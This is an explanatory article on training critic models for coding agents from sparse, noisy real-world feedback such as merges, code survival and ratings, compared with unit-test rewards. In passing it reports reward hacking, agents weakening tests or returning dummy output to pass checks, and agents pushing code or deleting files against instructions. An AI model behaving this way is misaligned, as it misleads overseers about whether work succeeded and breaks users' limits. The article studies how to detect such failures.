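# Training reward models from sparse and noisy human feedback, compared with verifiable rewards

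## What reward models, verifiable rewards and sparse feedback are

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the work of another AI system. Developers use the scores to train that system or to pick the best of several attempts at a task. When a program can check whether the work is right, developers can use the result as the score, which is called a verifiable reward. Most of the work people give to AI systems can't be checked this way, so the only feedback comes from the people who asked for the work, and they respond rarely, late and unreliably.

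Much of the evidence on this problem comes from coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands in a software project for a user. Suppose a developer asks one to add an export button to a sales page. The agent works for ten minutes and says it is finished. The developer tries the button and writes back, annoyed, that the exported file ignores the date filter and has to respect it. The agent changes the code. The developer then asks for a progress bar, and the agent adds it. The developer never rates the work or thanks the agent, but rewrites a dozen lines of the date handling by hand and, a week later, merges everything into the project's main code.

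The three requests are hard to label. The merge suggests that all of them succeeded, but the first attempt had a fault bad enough for the developer to complain about, and the developer threw away some lines from the second. The complaint is about the first request, though it came at the start of the second. The developer didn't react to the progress bar, which could mean that it was fine or that they never looked at it.

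### Rewards from a program and rewards from a model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and over many rounds it learns to heat the room when it is cold.

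For a language model, the action is usually a whole response, and one number scores all of it. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the response, $\pi$ is the model in training and $r$ is the reward. The second term penalizes $\pi$ for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this training, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. For an agent, $y$ is the trace, which is the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool outputs on the task. The formula does not specify where $r$ comes from.

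The reward can come from a program, such as a unit test, which runs one piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test might give an export function five orders from March and two from April, set the filter to March, and check that it returns five rows. *What Broke & Why* (2026) finds such rewards attractive because the program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, and engineers know exactly what computation they are training the model to satisfy. It also concedes that a verifiable reward needs a verifiable task, and open-ended helpfulness mostly isn't one.

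Otherwise $r$ can come from a reward model, a second neural network trained on human judgments or other labels. A critic is a reward model for agents. It takes in the agent's trace and outputs a score, usually an estimate of the probability that the work succeeded.

Learned reward models were first developed for tasks that are hard to specify. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model so that the predicted probability of preferring clip A to clip B was $e^{r(A)}/(e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)})$, where $r$ is the predicted reward summed over the clip, and trained the agent on the predicted reward. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Because people make mistakes even when the answer is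 obvious, the researchers also built in a 10% chance that any given answer was random. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to general requests, using 40 contractors and a reward-model dataset of 33,000 prompts. Labellers preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Human labels were scarce in both projects because they cost money, but the researchers could choose what to have labelled and pay for an answer, whereas the users of a deployed agent decide for themselves whether to respond.

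Mathematics problems come with answers, so solutions can be graded without human feedback. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one by its final answer alone, and trained a "verifier" to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. Choosing the highest-scored of 100 new solutions helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, replaced the learned reward model $r$ on such tasks with a function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method at large scale, with answer matching for mathematics and test cases for code. A first version of the model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a competition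 mathematics exam during training. The company, DeepSeek, did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks because of reward hacking (raising the measured reward without doing the task better), but still used them for general helpfulness. According to Lambert, most of the innovation is now in the stage of training that uses verifiable rewards. Researchers are also working on tasks whose answers can't be checked this way. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded responses against a list of criteria written for each task and turned the grades into a reward. They reported relative gains of up to 31% on a medical benchmark over rewards based on a language model's direct rating.

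### Sparse, delayed and noisy

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the feedback on real coding agents as sparse, delayed and noisy. They split traces into segments, each running from a user request to the point where the agent declares itself finished. The developer with the export button therefore produced three segments.

Feedback is sparse when most segments have no label. Wang and colleagues studied 151,837 segments from real use of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and could link 6% to a decision on whether to merge. Only 4% had a label for code survival, the share of a segment's lines that remain in the final merged change. Asking users for ratings also produces few labels. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) showed a five-star prompt after every segment, but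 across more than 36,000 sessions, users rated only about 5% of interactions. The average rating was 4.07 stars. Rated sessions contained noticeably more user messages than unrated ones, so users who rate are probably more engaged, although the two groups of sessions were similar on the other 14 features the team measured.

Delayed feedback makes it less clear which work a label refers to. A merge comes at the end, so every segment that contributed to it gets the same label, including work that a later segment overwrote. The length of the delay depends partly on the product. The company Cursor turns user reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. In Cursor's own comparison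 test, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often after such training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to make feedback rarer but clearer, since the user will be judging a complete outcome.

Feedback is noisy when the labels it does provide are wrong or only loosely tied to success. A user may rate a first impression, click the wrong star, or find the bug a day later. A user may also merge code after repairing it by hand. Chen and colleagues found that ratings correlated only weakly with whether the agent's session included pushing code to the shared repository (0.12) or committing it (0.10). Noise in the ratings must explain some of this, but people also push unfinished work, so the figures mainly show that ratings and code activity can't substitute for each other. Because of noise, training at Cursor needs large batches of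 interactions before any progress shows.

Unit tests avoid some of these problems. Once written, they give every attempt a result within minutes, and on a benchmark, where a task is normally a single segment, it is clear which work the result applies to. But they are sparse in a different sense. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) points out that a pass or fail result cannot distinguish a nearly correct attempt from other failed ones. Tests are also noisy, because those taken from real software projects are often too specific or unrelated to the problem the agent had to fix. And someone has to write the tests first, which nobody had done for the date filter.

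### Measuring a critic: best-of-K, AUC and calibration error

Suppose the agent makes six attempts at the export button, a critic scores each, and a careful engineer establishes which ones really work.

| Attempt | Critic's score | Works? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.8 | no |
| C | 0.7 | yes |
| D | 0.3 | no |
| E | 0.2 | yes |
| F | 0.1 | no |

Best-of-K means producing K attempts at a task and keeping the one the critic ranks first. With K = 6, the critic keeps attempt A, which works, whereas a random pick would work half the time. The best-of-K success rate is the share of kept attempts that work, measured over several hundred tasks because a single task gives only a yes or a no.

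AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. Three successes and three failures make nine pairs. A scores above all three failures, C above D and F, and E above F only. The success therefore scores higher in six of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.67. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

Calibration error treats the scores as predicted success rates and measures how far off they are. The three attempts that score above 0.5 average 0.8, and two of them work, a rate of 0.67. The three below 0.5 average 0.2, and one works, a rate of 0.33. The gap is 0.13 in both groups, so the calibration error is 0.13. Real evaluations do the same arithmetic with thousands of attempts and narrower groups. As an example of poor calibration, Shum and colleagues describe a critic whose score of 0.9 corresponds to a 60% chance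 of being right.

A critic can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Swapping the scores of C and F leaves A with the highest score, so the best-of-6 result does not change, but the AUC drops to 0.33, below the 0.5 expected from random scores, and the calibration error rises to 0.47. Halving every score in the original table keeps the order the same, so neither the best-of-6 result nor the AUC changes. But the critic now predicts an average success rate of 0.25 for a set in which half the attempts work, so the calibration error is 0.25.

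Shum and colleagues saw this with two real critics, which improved the choice among attempts by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Their AUCs differed by 0.095, and one was about three times better calibrated. When each served as the reward in reinforcement learning, the better-calibrated critic produced steady improvement, while training with the other eventually collapsed. They suggest that this happened because choosing among attempts depends only on the top score, while training uses the score of every attempt, including the mediocre ones. The data are too limited to confirm that explanation. The experiment compared only one pair of critics, which differed in both AUC and calibration, so it cannot separate the effects of the two.

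### Two comparisons between critics and tests

A claim that critics do better or worse than unit tests can refer to either of two comparisons, depending on which labels trained the critic and which labels graded it. Evidence for one comparison is often not evidence for the other. Some experiments mix the two kinds of label. For example, Wang and colleagues train critics partly on human outcomes and then use unit tests to grade many of the critics' choices.

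One comparison is between a critic trained on human outcomes, such as merges, and unit tests. They use different standards of success, and if they disagree about an attempt, the tests may have missed the date filter or the developer may have merged a bug. There is some evidence that the standards do diverge. Chen and colleagues compared two models from 2025 and found GPT-5 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, while users rated Claude Sonnet 4 higher on four of the seven matching kinds of task. Some of those kinds of task may have had as few as 35 ratings, so the count of four could easily change. Wang and colleagues trained critics on benchmark traces alone and tested them on real use, where they did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.48 for predicting merges and 0.45 for code survival. They take this as confirmation that passing tests doesn't align with real-world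 success. But the same critics also chose worse than chance on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues where unit tests define success. When they picked from eight attempts, 45.6% of their picks passed, compared with 57.9% of random picks. This weakens the inference, because part of the failure probably comes from the critics themselves.

The other comparison is between a critic trained on test results and the tests themselves. Shum and colleagues ran tests on the agents' attempts, labelled each trace by the result, and trained the critic to predict that label from the trace. The comparison treats the test results as correct, so any disagreement counts as the critic's error. Such a critic can still be useful because it needs no tests for a new task, does not have to run the code, and gives a graded score where tests give a pass or a fail. But it can also learn the errors in its labels.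 Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on labels from an answer key, which counted a solution as correct even if flawed reasoning reached the right number. Similarly, if no test covers the date filter, the labels don't train the critic to give a lower score to an export that ignores the filter.

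## Attaching real outcomes to pieces of an agent's work

Developers merge or reject a whole change, but a critic learns from individual segments. Wang and colleagues therefore used the logs of ordinary OpenHands conversations to work out, after the fact, which segments had produced the code that developers kept.

### From conversations to segments and commits

The raw log has a timestamped record of each call to the language model, containing the text the model received and the text it produced. Wang and colleagues sort the records by time and start a new segment when a record's earlier messages no longer match those in the previous record, or when the agent's set of tools changes. A mismatch usually means that the agent has replaced a long history with a summary, so this rule could split one long request in two. A segment also ends when the agent calls a tool named "finish". The user's next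 message then starts a new segment, even if it is a complaint about the work in the previous one.

The next step is to find the code each segment produced. Most software projects store their history with git, a program that saves edits in batches called commits, each with a 40-character identifier. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to the project's main code. Other developers can comment on it, ask for revisions or add their own commits before someone merges or closes it.

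When an agent makes a commit, git prints a confirmation that includes the commit's identifier, and the trace records it. Wang and colleagues search the tool outputs for these confirmations, for messages showing that git has moved a branch forward to newer commits, and for commits that name OpenHands as co-author. They ignore identifiers that a trace merely mentions, and match the rest against the commits in the pull request. The branch messages look the least reliable, because git prints the same message when an agent downloads commits that somebody else made.

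A segment gets no survival label if the evidence is ambiguous. Omitting a label loses one training example, but a wrong label trains the critic to rate bad work as good or good work as bad, and with a few thousand labels in total, there is little correct evidence to outweigh the error. This rule excludes many segments. For example, when a developer commits the agent's edits by hand, the tool output may contain no trace of the commit.

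Checking each commit's authorship matters because pull requests often mix the work of people and agents. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) inspected 325 merged pull requests that a public dataset attributes to coding agents. Agents had made all the substantive changes in 67.1% of these pull requests, a person had made some of them in 21.8%, and people had made all of them in 6.2%.

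### Code survival and the merge label

The formula for the code survival of segment $s_i$ is

$$\text{survival}(s_i)=\frac{\sum_{c\in C_i}\text{lines in final}(c)}{\sum_{c\in C_i}\text{lines total}(c)}$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of commits in the segment, and the count covers added and modified lines. Suppose the agent's first attempt at the export button produced two commits, one of 80 lines, of which 60 remain at the end, and one of 20 lines, of which 5 remain. Survival is $(60+5)/(80+20)=0.65$. The formula adds the lines before dividing, so the larger commit counts for more. Averaging the two commits' rates, 0.75 and 0.25, would give 0.5.

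The merge label is simpler, since all the segments of a pull request share it. With invented line counts for the other two requests, the developer's three segments come out like this:

| Segment | Lines committed | Lines in the final change | Code survival | Merge label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export button | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | merged |
| Date filter | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | merged |
| Progress bar | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | merged |

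Survival at least gives the segments different scores, but their order is questionable. The attempt that ignored the date filter scores higher than the one that repaired it, because survival counts lines regardless of how much each one matters. The progress bar gets a perfect score even if nobody ever looked at it.

The way lines are matched can also cause errors. Wang and colleagues treat a line as surviving if the final change contains the same text, in the same file, with the same type of change. Renaming a variable or moving a function to another file therefore counts as removing the agent's work. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) found that counting moved and edited lines as deleted cut the median life of a line from 3.0 years to 1.3, across 32.5 million lines from 120 projects. This also lowers measured survival within a single pull request, though probably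 by less, since most are open for much less time. Lines can also disappear for reasons unrelated to their quality. About a quarter of the lines in one of Gurov's samples disappeared when someone deleted the whole file or removed more than 20 lines of it at once.

Survival is also measured only up to the merge. Rahman and colleagues followed merged code to the end of 2025. Giving each pull request equal weight, they found that later commits had changed 24% of the lines from assistants such as Copilot and Codex, 38% of those from Devin, a more autonomous agent, and 35% of human lines in the same projects. Only about a third of the commits that changed agent code were bug fixes, so measuring survival past the merge would pick up some real faults along with a lot of ordinary maintenance.

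Merge labels have a different weakness, since developers reject pull requests for many reasons. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests from coding agents. They found a clear technical failure in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were duplicates, had gone stale or had some other procedural problem, and 33.1% had no visible explanation. The sample excluded pull requests without human comments. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 600 rejected pull requests and found that 38% had received no meaningful human review, while 22% failed because of the code itself.

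Merges look like more trustworthy labels than rejections. Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers had asked for revisions or added commits themselves in 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests, often to supply missing tests or follow the project's conventions. Most of the others drew no visible objections, though that can also mean that nobody checked them carefully. A critic trained on merge labels will probably learn more from the successes than from the failures, many of which have causes unrelated to the agent.

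### How many segments get a label

The 151,837 OpenHands segments come from 38,241 conversations, or about four per conversation. Of these segments, 5,349 (4%) have a survival label and 9,750 (6%) have a merge label. Wang and colleagues put a disproportionate share of the labeled segments into the test set, where all 1,547 segments have a merge label and 1,083 have a survival label. As a result, only 2.8% of training segments have a survival label and 5.5% have a merge label.

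The labelled segments are also unrepresentative, because only segments with a commit get a survival label. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs. About 59% of the lines that agents wrote reached a commit, and developers left out most of the rest. If a developer discards everything in a segment, it gets no label, although its true value is close to zero.

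The same sessions show why high survival can be ambiguous. When the agent wrote almost all of the committed code, 65% of its lines reached a commit, compared with 56% when the developer also wrote some of it. Baumann and colleagues can't tell whether the agent did better work in those sessions or the developers checked less. An automatic security scan found about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the commits that came almost entirely from agents, which suggests less checking, though the kinds of project may also have differed.

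### Ratings, accepted code and the user's next message

Star ratings are easier to attribute to a specific piece of work, because Chen and colleagues asked for each one as soon as the agent stopped. Low ratings often had a concrete cause. The team inspected 20 low-rated sessions and found repeated problems such as failed tests and missing dependencies. But most users who gave ratings did so in only one session, which makes it hard to adjust for unusually generous or harsh raters.

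Products that suggest code while a developer types can record whether the developer accepts each suggestion, which produces plentiful data that is hard to interpret. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) reported that developers accepted 27% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions, against 10% for an earlier tool, and warned that such differences are a poor guide to how valuable a system is. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether acceptance reflects value by giving 243 programmers 35 minutes to solve short coding tasks, some without help and the others with one of seven language models. How often people accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat tracked how helpful they thought the model was, but not how well they did. Most of the participants were students, so professionals working on their own projects might be better judges.

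The user's next message is more informative because it can explain what went wrong. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 chatbot conversations. More than half of these messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. In one of the two datasets, the rare praise often came from people who were encouraging the model to break its safety rules. When asked to detect feedback, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained it, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

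Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite the responses that users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. In one comparison, including the complaints raised the trained model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short problems, from 6.38 to 6.86, but lowered its score on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, from 28.0 to 23.4.

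Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute such results to the use of a language model as the grader. In real conversations, a model that saw the feedback fixed the problem 89% of the time, compared with 70% without it. Yet when only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, a language model judge preferred that version just 34% of the time. The same judge had also determined whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on this in the real conversations. Agreement was strong for errors that the researchers had planted, and feedback raised the success rate on those from 86% to 96%, so the messages do seem to contain useful information.

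It is harder to turn this feedback into a label for success or failure. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to judge which pieces of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% did. In their example of feedback that shouldn't, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Treating that message as a complaint would teach a critic that a good recipe was a failure. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tried to predict which responses users had themselves marked as unsatisfying. Their best method scored about 33% on a measure where guessing scores 17.8%, and some models mistook an ordinary change of topic for dissatisfaction. In the coding sessions in Baumann and colleagues' data, developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts, yet a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100.

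A user's silence is also an unreliable sign of success. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to examine 100,000 chatbot conversations. The model found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Many of the users had sent only one message, so they had no chance to complain within the conversation. But even in longer conversations, users gave no overt sign of about half of the failures.

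### Choosing between merge labels and survival labels

A team training a critic on its own logs must often choose between merge labels, which are coarse but cover more segments, and survival labels, which are rarer but describe each segment separately. Wang and colleagues had nearly twice as many merge labels as survival labels, but segments from the same pull request share a single merge decision, so ten of them may add little more information than one. Gurov had a similar problem with lines of code, which developers tend to add and remove together. Nine of the 15 effects in that study looked statistically significant only when each line was counted as independent evidence.

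Wang and colleagues made survival their main label after it produced the better critic in their tests. Merge labels still make sense for a team whose developers usually commit by hand, because few of its segments would have commits of their own. A team that controls the product can get more survival labels by recording authorship as the code is written. The sessions in *SWE-chat* come from a logging tool that links each session to its commits and marks which lines the agent wrote, so nobody has to search old tool outputs for commit identifiers.

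## Defining rubric features and labelling every trace

More than 90% of OpenHands segments have no merge or survival label, but every segment has a trace. Wang and colleagues therefore defined 24 rubric features, such as "insufficient testing", that an annotator can mark by reading the trace. The features describe how the agent worked and how the user reacted, so a critic can learn even from segments whose outcome is unknown.

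### The 24 features

Thirteen features describe faults in the agent's behaviour. The examples below mostly come from the instructions that Wang and colleagues wrote for the annotator.

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood intention | The user wanted a summary and the agent produced a rewrite |
| Did not follow instruction | The agent pushed to the main branch after the user forbade it |
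| Insufficient analysis | The agent rebuilt something the project already had |
| Insufficient clarification | The agent guessed which time zone to use |
| Improper tool use or setup | The agent got a command's syntax wrong |
| Looping | The agent repeated a failed action three or more times |
| Insufficient testing | The agent wrote a new parser and never ran it |
| Insufficient debugging | The agent ignored an error message and carried on |
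| Incomplete implementation | The agent left placeholders or code that cannot run |
| File management errors | The agent overwrote a settings file or left unneeded files behind |
| Scope creep | The agent added a dashboard nobody had requested |
| Risky actions | The agent deleted existing project files without permission |
| Other agent issue | Any other fault |

Nine features describe the user's next message. One classifies the user's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral. The other eight record whether the user restates the request, corrects a detail, changes direction, asks for a step such as a commit or merge, objects to slowness or excess, shows frustration, asks the agent to undo something, or raises any other concern. The first four of these eight overlap, so the annotator normally picks only one, and a change of direction takes priority.

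The annotator's choice of label affects whether the agent is blamed. When the developer complains that the export ignores the date filter, the annotator could mark a correction, which implies that the agent got a detail wrong. But the original request never mentioned the filter, so the annotator could also mark a change of direction, in which case the agent may have done nothing wrong.

The last two features separate infrastructure failures outside the agent's control, such as a network outage, from those the agent caused, such as a server it left running that later blocks another from starting.

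Follow-up features exist only where the user replied. The developer never responded to the progress bar, so that segment has no follow-up labels, and marking it "no complaint" would count a missing reply as approval. A critic that scores work as soon as the agent finishes also has no reply to use, even if the user writes one later.

### Drafting the features and marking the segments

To draft the list, Wang and colleagues sampled real conversations and traces from SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks with unit tests. They asked two language models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, what distinguished the successes from the failures. Experts then merged overlapping suggestions, split broad ones and tightened the definitions, repeating the process until the list stopped changing.

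Seven of the agent faults had already appeared among 15 features that Chen and colleagues developed in the same way to predict star ratings. They also gave five models a simple prompt to propose features without experts, and the best two proposed 12 of the 15, by the researchers' own matching. Models can evidently suggest most of the ideas, so the experts' main contribution may be definitions that an annotator can apply consistently.

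Wang and colleagues used o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to annotate the traces. It reads a segment's trace and the user's next message, if there is one, and fills in a form with a mark for each feature and short explanations that cite evidence. Segments without a reply get a shorter form. The instructions require o3 to give specific evidence for every fault and to mark a feature as absent when it is unsure.

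The researchers never show o3 the merge decision, the survival score or anything else produced later. If o3 were told that a developer had rejected the change, it might mark more faults, and the features would then partly reflect the rejection. The user's reply still reveals some information about the outcome, because a request to merge the code strongly suggests that the change was merged.

Nobody checked o3's marks against human judgement. Wang and colleagues measured how well their trained critic reproduces the marks, which they say does not measure "human-verified correctness". o3 could have marked too few faults or too many. The rule for uncertain cases should make it miss some, yet it marked about 40% of the test traces as failing to follow an instruction, which seems high. When Chen and colleagues had o3 and two other models predict users' star ratings from full traces, all three tended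 to predict lower ratings than the users gave. Human labels for even a few hundred segments would show which features to trust.

### Do the features predict success?

Wang and colleagues checked each yes-or-no feature by comparing success rates with and without it:

$$\Delta = P(\text{success}\mid\text{feature present})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{feature absent})$$

Suppose 100 of the 200 segments with insufficient testing succeed, and 520 of the 800 other segments succeed. Then $\Delta$ is $0.50-0.65=-0.15$, so segments with insufficient testing have a success rate 15 percentage points lower than the others.

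The researchers used Fisher's exact test to judge whether chance could explain each difference. The test's p-value is the probability that random pairing, with the totals fixed (200 segments with the feature and 620 successes), would produce a split at least as unlikely as the observed one. With 23 features and the usual threshold of 0.05, about one would pass by chance even if none were related to success. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and accepts the first $k$ results. This keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted results to about 5%.

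The table gives $\Delta$ in percentage points for ten of the features. Parentheses mark differences that did not pass the correction.

| Feature | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | (+1) |
| Insufficient testing | −21 | −14 | (−1) |
| Insufficient debugging | −18 | −15 | (+2) |
| Insufficient analysis | −15 | −15 | −4 |
| Misunderstood intention | −25 | −16 | −5 |
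| Looping | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| File management errors | (−2) | (−3) | +6 |
| Risky actions | (+19) | (0) | +5 |
| Scope creep | (−2) | −5 | +4 |
| User asks to undo work | none | none | −13 |

On the benchmarks, each of the first four faults is associated with a success rate 14 to 21 points lower. Since o3 never saw the test results, its marks must contain real information about whether the code works. They may be less informative about the individual faults. A hard task makes an agent more likely both to skip debugging and to fail, so better debugging might not recover the 18 points. o3 may also mark several faults whenever the work looks wrong, and "code that cannot run" is almost the same as failing the tests. Comparing attempts at the same task would at least remove the effect of difficulty.

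In real use, most of the differences are small, and several have the wrong sign. Segments in which the agent looped, for example, succeeded 6 points more often than the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to noisy outcome labels and the difficulty of assigning credit across several requests. Random label errors would shrink the differences towards zero, but they wouldn't make a harmful fault look helpful, so the positive signs need another explanation.

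One possible explanation is the way segments get their labels. An agent that loops and never recovers will often produce no commit, so its segment has no outcome to count. The looping segments that remain are mostly ones where the agent eventually recovered. Looping may also be more common on long tasks, whose users have more reason to persist until the code is good enough to merge. And if a user complains about a fault and the agent fixes it in the next segment, the eventual merge counts as a success for both segments.

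Other features may raise measured success directly. Unneeded files and unrequested functions add lines, which count towards code survival if nobody deletes them. Pushing code without permission is risky, but it also moves the code closer to a merge. The analysis doesn't test any of these explanations. I don't know which one applies to scope creep, but the missing failures seem the most likely explanation for the looping result.

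The 13-point drop after a request to undo work is in the expected direction, and Wang and colleagues link it to code survival. Part of that link is built into the measure, because an agent that obeys the request deletes the lines whose survival is measured.

The researchers also combined each feature's p-values across datasets, and looping was highly significant overall. But p-values don't show the direction of an effect, so the combined result doesn't show that looping is associated with failure on benchmarks and with success in real use. The tests also treat every segment as independent, although many belong to the same pull request or are attempts at the same task, which makes the p-values too small.

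The features are also only weakly related to star ratings. The best model that Chen and colleagues trained on their 15 features had a correlation of only 0.29 with users' ratings, and the two most useful features were the user's sentiment and whether the agent pushed code. Ratings don't depend on a merge, so flaws in the merge and survival labels can't fully explain why the features predict outcomes so weakly. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) concludes that the features that predict success can differ between benchmarks and production. A team that subtracted a point for every fault would therefore score real work inaccurately, and needs outcome labels to learn how much each feature matters.

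### Criteria written for each task

A fixed list can record that the agent tested too little, but it has no entry for the date filter. The alternative is to write new criteria for each task. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), one agent explores the project and writes a checklist, which a separate model uses to grade the proposed code changes.

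The checklist covers four areas: whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether they meet the request, whether they avoid shortcuts such as weakening a test, and whether the code should run correctly. Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$ of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential). The grading model gives it a mark $s_i$ of 1 if the change meets it and 0 otherwise, and the score is

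$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For the export button, an agent that had read the sales page's code might write these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | First attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Exported rows respect the page's date filter | 3 | 0 |
| Edits stay within the sales page's files | 2 | 1 |
| No existing test becomes weaker | 2 | 1 |
| An empty selection gives a valid file | 1 | 1 |

The first attempt scores $5/8$, or 0.63, and the checklist shows why.

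The agent finds such criteria by reading the project. The researchers' summary of *Agentic Rubrics* (2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. With access to the code, the agent named the file to change, the interface to preserve and a special case to handle. Without access, it only required the change to touch "the right code path" and fix the behaviour. When the researchers used the rubric scores to choose among 16 attempts, removing access lowered performance by 4.0 percentage points with one coding model and 1.4 with another.

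Raghavendra and colleagues found that the scores separated changes that passed the benchmark's tests from those that failed with an AUC of 0.886. They also examined changes that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. One of these dealt with a crash caused by a missing component by returning a dummy empty box instead of fixing the cause. GPT-5 judged 54% of the failed criteria in such cases to be useful and the other 46% to be redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise mistaken. The split is only a rough estimate because people did not make these judgements.

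The grading was consistent, though consistent grades could still be wrong. The researchers had GPT-5 grade 100 criteria five times each, and its answer changed for only 2% of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 9% of those written by a weaker model.

Outside coding, Gunjal and colleagues used a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood over the first four hours. The essential criteria require the response to give the formula for the full correction and recommend about 150 units, instead of the 780 that the formula gives. An important criterion requires it to explain why the first dose is only partial. An optional criterion covers background on the test result, and a "pitfall" criterion covers the danger of correcting too fast.

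Giving the criteria's author a reference answer raised the trained models' score on a medical benchmark from 32.0% to 35.9%. Models trained with criteria written by people scored 34.8%. In a separate comparison, removing labels such as "essential" did not reduce performance, so the content of the criteria probably matters more than their exact weights.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same criteria for every question, requiring responses to be correct, complete, concise and helpful. This worked worse than writing criteria for each question. The result is only weak evidence against the 24 features, because they are much more specific and Wang and colleagues use them as training labels, with success predicted separately. Raghavendra and colleagues grade only the final code change, which doesn't show whether the agent ran any tests, while the fixed features come from the whole trace.

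A fixed list makes it easier to train a critic, because every segment is labelled for the same features and the critic can learn to predict each one. Writing a checklist for each task cost Raghavendra and colleagues about $0.25. At that price, checklists for the 151,837 OpenHands segments would cost around $37,000, and the agent writing them would need a copy of each project as it stood at the time. The cost is easier to justify for a task with many attempts, because one checklist serves all of them and grading each attempt costs only $0.003.

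Reward models with fixed, named scores are older than either approach. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a model called ArmoRM to predict ratings for 19 qualities of a chat response, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, smaller network sets the weight of each quality based on the request, so that safety can matter more for a dangerous request than for a mathematics problem. Most of the qualities correlated strongly with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, chosen to bring the correlation to zero. The rubric features may need a similar check for length, since a longer trace gives an agent more chances to loop, misplace a file or do anything else on the list.

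ArmoRM uses named features to show why a response scored well, and its training data included ratings. Wang and colleagues use named features mainly because most of their segments have no other label.

### Why a critic has to reproduce the labels

Although o3 can mark all 24 features itself, running it on every new attempt instead of the critic would be slower and more expensive. In a test on ten segments, Wang and colleagues found that o3 averaged 17.0 seconds per segment, while their trained critic took 1.1 seconds to produce the same set of labels. Scoring eight attempts one after another would take o3 more than two minutes and the critic about nine seconds.

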